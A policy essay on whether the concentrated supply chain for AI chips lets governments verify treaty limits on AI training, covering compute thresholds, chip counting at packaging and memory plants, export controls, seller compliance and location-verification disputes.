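# Concentrated AI Chip Supply as Leverage for Verifying AI Safety Commitments

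## How limits on AI are tied to chips, and what checking them requires

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. The most capable AI systems need thousands of these chips working together, and a handful of factories make the most advanced ones. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that, if governments agree to limit AI development, they could check one another's compliance by counting and tracking chips.

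Chip supply can be concentrated in two ways. Concentration of plants means that production takes place at few sites, which inspectors need so that they have few places to count chips. Concentration of control means that one state, or a group of allies, can withhold supply from others, which negotiators need if they are looking for something to offer or threaten. The first can exist without the second. For example, if the world's only chip factory sold to every buyer, plants would be concentrated but nobody would control supply.

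### What a limit would forbid

Chips help mainly with verifying promises about the scale of AI, and less with promises to test models before release or guard them against theft. The most detailed draft agreement on such limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a chip performs). Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

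The ban would restrict AI training immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already above the limit by mid-2025. Nobody can take back models that the public has downloaded, so the draft adds a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

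A compute threshold is an amount of compute (computing capacity or work done) above which an agreement forbids an activity or requires parties to declare it. Proposals differ widely on where to set these thresholds. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which give a figure for an outright ban. Those figures range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread. Existing law uses thresholds to trigger duties rather than bans. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk (*Beyond Training*, 2026). A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

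FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, and a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Speed is usually given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster's speed multiplied by its running time gives the most operations it can perform, so a limit on training can be converted into a limit on hardware. Their draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, because they reason that a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

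### Why compute stands in for capability, and how badly

The drafters would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing finished models does not solve this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which also proposes a threshold regime, rejects tests as the main trigger because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

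*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the positive case for tying limits on AI to compute. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. Developers paid for this growth because more compute produced better models. According to scaling laws, a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, though the laws are much less reliable about particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Chips are also easier to track and measure than the other ingredients of AI. A chip sits in one place and has a known speed, while anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody has a good measure of talent.

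Sastry and colleagues sum up these advantages as four properties: compute is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Detectability and quantifiability help with counting chips, while excludability helps with withholding them. Concentrated supply helps with both, which is probably why discussions of chip "leverage" so often conflate the two purposes.

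Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time, though, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less of it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. The two main thresholds in the MIRI draft are a hundredfold apart. At a threefold yearly reduction, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. At sixtyfold, the same drop would take about fourteen months. No fixed threshold can be made durable under that much uncertainty, so the MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms and lets a technical body change the thresholds quickly.

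Developers can also gain capability outside the large training run. They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or spend more compute on inference (running a model) so that a finished model works longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* examined the threshold rules enacted so far and found that none attaches any duty to inference. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

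That verdict seems too strong for a treaty whose parties can revise the numbers, but it does show what chip counting can achieve. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model. These proposals concentrate on training because counting chips can help catch someone making a dangerous model but is a poor way to catch someone using one.

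### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's B300, which made up 63 per cent of the company's AI chip sales by unit at the end of 2025, begins as a design file. An inspector has nothing to count at this stage, and a thief could copy the file, but the design fixes the size of the silicon and the amount of memory, and later counts depend on those figures.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, then prints the design onto silicon wafers 12 inches across, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. Inspectors could count wafers, dies per wafer and the share of dies that pass testing, usually 50 to 85 per cent. Counting is harder because phone and PC processors are made on the same kind of production line, and AI chips account for only about a tenth of the output.

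Memory is a clearer sign of AI chip production. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. TSMC joins memory and logic through advanced packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS, which places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that HBM and this kind of packaging are used almost exclusively for AI. If an inspector could visit only one site, the packaging plant would be a good choice, because that is where logic and memory first become a recognisable AI chip.

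The counts at these steps constrain one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, works out how many wafers a given output of chips must have used:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that pass × share of packages that pass)

Inspectors can reverse the formula and use the number of wafers entering a plant to predict how many chips should leave it. They can make two more predictions from memory deliveries and packaging runs. If a packaging plant took in memory for 100,000 chips and shipped 90,000, inspectors would want to see the scrap. They would also have to allow for chips still in production, because logic wafers leave the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip goes on sale, and packaging starts about eight weeks before sale.

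Epoch AI built this model to study shortages, and its precision is limited without access to the factories. Its estimates of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13 per cent higher than those of another research firm, SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. Outside estimates that differ by this much cannot show whether a plant has lost track of 3 per cent of its chips. To detect such a loss, inspectors would need the manufacturers' own records of wafers and yields.

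After packaging, other companies mount the chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and ship them to data centres. Inspectors who could previously monitor chips passing through a few buildings now have to track them individually through distributors, resellers and customs. The MIRI draft would require a register of every sizeable cluster, with location, chip type, quantity and serial numbers where available, plus 14 days' notice before any chip moves.

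The data centre itself provides cruder evidence. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But many data centres do no AI training, so MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier study of verification methods recommends tracking chips first and buildings second.

### Verification, enforcement and export control

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, while enforcement means making it comply or penalizing it for a breach. Evidence alone does not stop a state that cheats openly, so for that case Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, at the extreme, active disruption of the state's AI projects.

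An export control is a supplier state's own rule about which goods its companies may sell to whom, and the buyer's government need not agree to it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) classify ways of checking where exported chips are, who holds them and what they are doing. They think the same methods could help to monitor a future international agreement. Export controls and international agreements differ, however, in whose permission the checker needs. Washington can order an American exporter to report on its customers, but it would need China's consent to send inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

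The United States has controlled AI chips in this way since 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. It also required licences for goods bound for supercomputers and chip production in China, and applied to certain products made outside the United States. On 17 October 2023, BIS revised the test for a restricted chip. It dropped the speed of connections between chips, kept a performance threshold, and added a threshold for performance density (performance relative to the chip's area) to prevent workarounds. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the strictest category covered chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance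 density was high enough. An H100 scores 15,840, more than three times the higher threshold. The revision also addressed companies based in countries of concern that set up servers abroad, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). US policy has changed several times since.

### Three tasks

Any regime that limits AI through chips must do three things, which Scher and colleagues set out in their draft. Koopmanschap and Barten give a test of success for each.

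One task of verification is to ensure that declared facilities don't use their monitored chips in ways the agreement forbids. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work, such as running existing models, from prohibited training. They could watch power draw and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be sufficient, but their confidence relies on a last resort, which is to switch the chips off if doubts remain and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would work, but it would also stop all the useful work the chips were doing. It also requires the host government to let inspectors into the facility.

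Verification also requires monitoring every new chip. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would begin at the logic and memory factories and continue until each chip is installed in a declared facility. Any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this feasible today because so few plants matter.

The remaining task is to find chips that already exist outside the regime. Factory inspections can't catch chips that have already left the factory, so governments would have to rely on old sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence. Scher and colleagues insist on the search even though new production would soon far exceed the old stock, because the hidden chips could be enough to train a dangerous system even if they were a small share of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become impossible before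 the others do, as better algorithms shrink the cluster that a violator would need.

The search for old chips also depends on how well inspectors track new ones. If every new chip is monitored, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, and any chips it misses become less of a problem over time because AI chips typically last only a few years. If new chips escape monitoring, inspectors have to keep searching.

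Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would each verify that the other was doing all this at home. This omission matters because the three positions in this debate differ on how much a narrow supply chain helps in checking an agreement. The first is that it helps enough to make verification workable. The second is that the supply chain does give leverage over AI development, but that smuggling undermines this leverage and it weakens as algorithms improve and production spreads. The third is that chips become checkable when governments consent to inspection, which matters more than the number of factories.

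## The case that concentrated supply makes verification workable

This argument began as an answer to a sampling problem. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. An inspector could then pick chips at random and read their snapshots to determine whether any had been used in a forbidden training run. Sampling works well on chips the inspector knows about. If one chip in a hundred was used in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the owner keeps those chips in an undeclared building, no sample will include them.

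Shavit therefore needed a complete list of AI chips and their owners, and proposed starting it at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the generations suited to AI training (smaller numbers are more advanced). Inspectors would register the chips there, and each company that later held them would be responsible for them until it passed them on. If chips went missing, investigators would start with the last holder.

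Sastry and colleagues generalised the argument the following year with their four properties: detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by a concentrated supply chain. They rated compute high on all four, and did not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any. Algorithms, for example, are hard to withhold. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

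In their view, the concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties. A count of chips is of little use unless it is nearly complete, which is easier to achieve when few plants make them. Refusing to sell chips has no effect if the buyer can buy them from another seller.

A narrow supply chain therefore offers three separate benefits. Inspectors have few places to count chips, which requires only that few plants make them. Security features can be built in by a few designers, though someone must also be able to make those designers cooperate. Finally, a supplier can refuse to sell to anyone who rejects monitoring, which requires that few actors control the supply.

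### Who makes what

The table shows how concentrated each production step is. The purchase shares are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers.

| Production step | Main suppliers | Share bought for the four designers' AI chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML only | Not applicable |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, about 90% | About 12% |
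| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Over 90% by value |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, nearly all | Over 90% |

Logic chip production is concentrated in even fewer sites than TSMC's 90 per cent share suggests. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made using versions of one TSMC process, the five-nanometre generation, which probably only two or three plants can run. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC in packaging that matches its scale or its yield (the share of output that works).

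ASML's monopoly is also useful for detecting secret chip plants, which inspectors would miss if they only counted chips at known ones. Shavit proposed watching the supply of lithography equipment so that other countries would notice a new plant before it made any chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Both arguments concern secret plants, but China's emerging domestic industry is already known, and inspectors could count its output only if Beijing let them in.

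*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. This suggests that chip production is easier to monitor, but it does not show how easily inspectors could track the goods afterwards.

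Because there are few plants, inspectors also need permission from few governments, but one of them is Taiwan's, which most states do not recognise. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for its chip plants. They also cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors stationed at the gates could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are a harder case because inspecting a vehicle from the outside cannot show what the chips inside it do.

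### Where to count

Epoch AI's purchase shares suggest that inspectors should count mainly at packaging and memory plants. Those plants work almost entirely for AI, while logic plants mostly serve other customers.

A diversion would be easier to notice in packaging than in wafer production. Epoch AI estimates that the world supplied between 3.2 and 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for the chips of 2025, so the four designers took around 400,000. If someone secretly diverted a tenth of those, the missing 40,000 wafers would be just over 1 per cent of total output, few enough to be mistaken for a defective batch of phone chips. TSMC's packaging lines had capacity for about 600,000 wafers, and over 90 per cent of it went to the same four companies. Diverting a tenth of their share would remove about 9 per cent of the lines' maximum output.

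Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. An inspector at the logic plant could see only the circuits, and would also have to search through many confidential designs from other companies to find the relevant ones.

Shavit wanted to register chips when the wafers are printed and guard the wafers from then on, because the facilities that cut up and package them seemed less concentrated than the plants that print them. That may have been right for chips in general, but the newer figures suggest that packaging is the more concentrated step for AI chips that use CoWoS.

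Counting AI chips at the packaging stage may get harder. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the four designers' share of CoWoS at roughly 80 to 85 per cent, after TSMC expanded its capacity. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for processors to support AI agents will raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. If many of these processors are general-purpose, inspectors will have to separate them from AI chips at the packaging plant too.

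Volume is also growing. TSMC could package between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports industry talk of nearly three times as many. Larger volumes at the same sites would mainly require more inspectors, but more sites would be a bigger problem. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, describes outside packaging firms adding capacity while Intel offers a competing method called EMIB. If these firms and Intel take much of the work, Shavit's original ranking could still turn out to be right.

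Also counting memory partly makes up for these weaknesses, since only three firms make HBM in volume. A memory count also includes stacks that go into chips that never pass through a TSMC packaging line. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just as the United States was tightening its export controls, and those stacks could go into such chips. Epoch AI does not track Huawei, Cambricon or other Chinese designers, so its figures describe the supply chain that serves American companies much better than the world's.

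The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for monitoring HBM, logic, testing, packaging and server assembly, so that verification doesn't rely on any one step. This seems right for a treaty between rivals, because a cheater would have to falsify records at several companies and make them agree. If money or access ran short, logic plants would be the place to cut back monitoring.

### Why follow chips instead of looking for data centres

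Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put chips first in verification, even though large data centres are conspicuous, because a government could spread its chips across smaller sites. They assume that the cheat is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. It could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 and train a single model across them. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to pick out because the world already has around 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts. Even if splitting the work made training 30 per cent more expensive, such a government could afford it.

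Searching for data centres would also lead inspectors to the wrong places. More than 80 per cent of data centre electricity goes to work other than AI, and some data centres house classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would end up looking for AI chips anyway. Scher and Thiergart think it makes more sense to follow the chips from the start, since fewer than 20 plants make them.

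The cluster that a violator would need is shrinking, which makes it harder to find by searching. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a register tracking every chip from the plant does not have this problem, because inspectors would notice 50 missing chips by the same method as 50,000. They concede that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the number needed falls. Even so, tracking should remain effective for longer than searching, which is probably the best reason to build the regime around production.

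All this applies to new chips. Scher and Thiergart admit that registering existing chips would be difficult because there are millions of them and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

### Stopping production as a last resort

If tracking fails, governments can halt chip production. The draft treaty would do this at any plant that inspectors could not track. If monitoring proved infeasible altogether, or smuggling could not be prevented, Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of all new AI chips.

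A halt is a sensible fallback because it is easier to verify than tracking. Inspectors must confirm that a few very large plants are making no AI chips, rather than find out where millions of chips went after they left the plant. Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their confidence in production monitoring on this fallback.

Counting at HBM production and CoWoS packaging would also make a halt less destructive. Governments could stop those two steps while logic plants kept making processors for phones and PCs, so most of the electronics industry could carry on. Inspectors would still have to check that the logic plants had not found another way to make AI chips.

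Halting production would still be an enormous step. The four designers spent about $52 billion on chip components in 2025, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines because HBM is so scarce. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which are most of the obstacles to a halt. A halt would also not affect the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips they count as already existing. Scher and colleagues offer a milder option, an annual production cap that would let owners replace ageing chips but keep any state from stockpiling chips to use after leaving the treaty.

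### Few designers to bring on board

Shavit's plan requires chips designed to keep reliable records. Each chip needs an identity that nobody can alter, a mechanism that blocks unapproved firmware (its built-in control software), and secret keys that an attacker cannot extract. A handful of companies design most AI chips. If Nvidia adds such a feature to a new model, every chip of that model has it, and inspectors don't have to install anything at the data centre.

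Chip designers have already taken a step in this direction for commercial reasons. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware. Customers who train expensive models on rented computers want to protect those models from theft, so designers may build some of the security a treaty would need even if there is no treaty.

The same hardware could help track chips. A chip could exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response times would show roughly where it was. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chip could protect it from the best-equipped intelligence agencies. They estimated in 2024 that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop and that replacing most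 of the existing stock would take more than a year after that. Until then, they propose sending people to count chips and install cameras.

Having few chip designers reduces the number of companies that must cooperate, but it does not make rivals trust the chips. Chinese inspectors would have reason to fear a back door in a chip designed by an American company, and having only one or two designers could worsen that fear. Shavit recommends publishing the security designs so that both sides can examine them. Someone could still tamper with the chips during manufacture, a problem Shavit leaves unsolved.

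None of this requires one country to dominate supply. Designers might add the features voluntarily, or their own governments might order them to. Threatening a designer's access to TSMC's factories would be necessary only if the designer refused and its government would not act.

### A supplier that can refuse

Shavit's scheme needs the continuing consent of those being inspected, which Shavit considers a virtue because it respects national sovereignty. But it gives a reluctant government little reason to agree beyond the wish to see its rivals inspected too. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would add an incentive, access to chips. Participating states would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met an international agency's safety and security standards. The agreement is modeled on the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not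 accept IAEA safeguards.

The agreement would begin with a registry of chips. Belfield thinks six companies could supply the reports for it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later stages would add random audits and security features on the chips. In the last stage, exporters would cut off countries that had not joined. Stockpiling would not protect those countries for long, because chips become outdated within a few years and AI companies have to keep buying them to stay competitive. Those countries would also struggle to find another source. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that TSMC's most advanced logic and packaging lines still could not meet demand in September 2026.

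Imposing the condition depends on concentrated control. Belfield counts five places that host the critical companies: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The other four are American allies or partners, so a small group could impose the condition. But no single government controls the whole chain, and Washington would need the others to keep cooperating. Belfield expects them to do so partly because states that regulate AI at home will not want to supply a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

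Export controls also make counting easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that restricting chips and chipmaking equipment reduces the number of countries with enough computing capacity to break an agreement, so fewer governments have to accept inspectors. Under the draft treaty, requests to sell AI chips to states that stay out would likewise be denied by default. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need unanimous approval from the treaty's executive council. Chips last a few years, whereas a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could keep making chips for many more.

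The two proposals give control to different countries. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, so it would have the most leverage over countries that import their chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead together and deny chips to any country that refuses to join. Under their plan, the threat of denial helps bring in third countries, but the two leaders need their own reasons to accept inspection.

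Belfield acknowledges that denying chips to a country encourages it to smuggle them, to find algorithms that need fewer of them and to build its own industry. If China, for example, opened five more advanced plants and admitted inspectors to all of them, counting the chips would take more staff and time, but a threat to withhold chips from China would lose most of its force.

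## The case that the leverage leaks and runs down

Belfield conceded that denying chips to a country encourages it to do without them, and the sceptics start from there. They accept that few suppliers make advanced AI chips today, but doubt that anyone can use this as leverage for long against a determined buyer.

Several groups each hold part of this position. Nvidia's management says that export controls strengthen its Chinese rivals. Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that mandatory tracking features could drive customers away. American senators accuse Nvidia of putting sales before security, and Chinese officials suspect that American chips contain hidden controls. Export control scholars add the rule of thumb, known as foreign availability, that a control fails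 once buyers can get the goods elsewhere.

These people want different things. Nvidia, for example, has lobbied to sell chips to China, while the senators want to keep the best ones out. They are also talking about export controls, so their arguments need an extra step before they count against a treaty.

### Withholding chips pays the buyer to build its own

The argument is that carrying out a threat to withhold chips gradually destroys the threat. A buyer who cannot rely on foreign supply will pay for a domestic source, even an inferior one, and chipmakers improve with money, guaranteed customers and practice. Once the domestic chips are an adequate substitute, threatening to withhold foreign ones no longer works.

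In Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the US export controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster (Fortune, 2025). Buyers who could not get American chips would use the "second best", according to DW. Huang also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). The fall is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a ban on sales cuts the seller's share even if local chips don't improve.

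The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rules include a legal test of the third premise. Officials assessing foreign availability must ask whether a product is actually available, comes from a non-US source, exists in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and is of comparable quality. A product counts as available if the target country makes it or can get it from a third country. A Chinese chip that was scarce or much slower than Nvidia's would fail this test, so the control would still look sound.

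The test suits a race better than a treaty. In a race, the control works if slower chips keep a rival behind. A treaty sets an absolute limit, which a developer can exceed with slower chips by using more of them. If a chip is a third as fast as an H100, a developer who can link three times as many will reach 10^24 FLOP just as soon. The "second best" chips can therefore undermine a treaty if they are good enough to reach the limit and are made where inspectors cannot count them.

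Dallas (2024), writing for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, thinks measuring foreign availability can make policymakers overconfident. A chokepoint works only if the supply chain is linear and the target cannot reach its goals without the final product. The second condition can fail because a Chinese developer who cannot buy a chip may be able to rent time on one from an American cloud provider, a gap that CSIS also criticises.

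Supporters of controls can reply that China would have built its own industry anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the national plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, four years before Washington began tightening its controls. The controls therefore did not prompt the plan, though they may have sped it up.

They can also reply that a buyer's money achieves little without chipmaking equipment. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that chip controls depend on China "not being able to make those chips itself", so controls on chipmaking equipment are the foundation. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, likewise blamed China's lag on manufacturing limits and immature software, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips whenever they could get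 them.

McGuire's reply is the stronger of the two, although withholding machines also gives the buyer a reason to build its own. The harder the machines are to copy, the longer withholding them delays the buyer.

One could test whether export controls drive China's push for self-sufficiency by watching what happens when Washington relaxes one. If Huang is right that they do, Chinese buyers should return to American chips and the push for domestic ones should weaken. If the push does not depend on the controls, it should continue.

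### Sellers who police their own customers

Tracking plans often rely on sellers for information. Belfield's registry, for instance, would begin with reports from Nvidia and five other companies. But a seller that discovers a customer is diverting chips loses that customer's business, so it has a reason not to look too hard. If sellers act on that incentive, their records will be least reliable about the customers who are diverting chips.

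Senators pressed this point when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of endangering the country for years to raise Nvidia's profits (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives Huang's account. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told the senators that smugglers were getting Nvidia's most advanced chips into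 China, which he had long denied.

The senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but the argument requires only an ordinary interest in sales.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. A company could meet that standard by never asking whether its customers divert chips. The testimony does not show that Nvidia did this, but a verification regime would need a stricter rule, such as a duty to investigate.

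The case for tracking doesn't depend on sellers being disinterested. Banks also profit from the customers they are legally required to check, and CSIS proposes a similar duty for cloud companies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors compare a seller's figures with those of memory makers and packaging plants. That would expose a designer that under-reported its output, but it would do less to expose a customer that lied about where the chips went, which is the problem in the Megaspeed case.

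Sellers do respond to pressure. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced a new chief compliance officer and tighter checks on foreign customers. In his statement, Huang added that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Sellers can be useful inspectors if their own reports start most investigations into diversion, but if governments and journalists usually discover diversions first, outsiders will have to do the job. According to Huang, Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the news media. Reporters also did the research for CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, which found that two of Nvidia's customers had Chinese owners, though ownership alone does not show that they diverted anything.

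Both cases support the sceptics. But sales that Nvidia quietly refuses go unreported, so public cases will tend to make sellers look worse than they are. Regulators could correct for this by publishing how each investigation began.

### Chips that report where they are

If a seller's assurance is not enough, the chip could report its own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to do this. Wessner and Sharma mainly criticize this bill.

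They assume that customers want hardware that no foreign government can watch or switch off. Compulsory monitoring makes customers fear that a government can do both, and rival firms can offer chips without monitoring. Customers would therefore move towards suppliers outside the system, and the system would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

Wessner and Sharma's main precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency backed in the 1990s and to which the government would have held keys. It provoked an international backlash, and European and Asian firms marketed the privacy of their alternatives. Wessner and Sharma also say that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worry that the US could control it through its software. Wessner and Sharma expect chip firms in France, Germany,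 the Netherlands and Israel to benefit in the same way, even if those firms' products are no better.

Nvidia opposes built-in controls. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares building in a remote off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Hackers could use such a switch too. The company doesn't object to optional software that the customer controls.

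Wessner and Sharma doubt that the evidence would be worth this loss of trust. A chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would not show which. A state that controls its own networks could fake the signals. Some data centres have no outside connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal has not necessarily been stolen.

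Supporters answer that a location check can reveal where a chip is without collecting the user's data. It also looks cheap. Wessner and Sharma themselves estimate that the software update would cost under $1 million and the network of reference servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. The serious objection that remains is trust.

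The Clipper comparison is also loose. The government's keys would have let it read private messages, which a location check does not do. Firms could also sell rival encryption without access to one of the world's few advanced chip plants. A "neutral" AI chip designer in France or Israel would probably need that access, and would have to compete for TSMC's capacity. If governments applied the monitoring rule at the plant instead of only to American brands, that designer could not offer an unmonitored chip. The concentration of chip plants therefore greatly weakens this argument, except where a country keeps its own plants outside the system.

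Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software, which had been optional, compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

If neoclouds move their orders to suppliers that don't require tracking, Wessner and Sharma will have been right. It will be harder to interpret their staying while advanced chips are scarce, because they may have no other supplier. Their choices will be better evidence once they can buy a comparable chip without tracking.

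### The H20 dispute

Chinese officials have already treated location checks as a threat. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with US limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China anyway in April 2025, then allowed them again in July.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain back doors, hidden means of access that would let a manufacturer control a device remotely. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips. The same week, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

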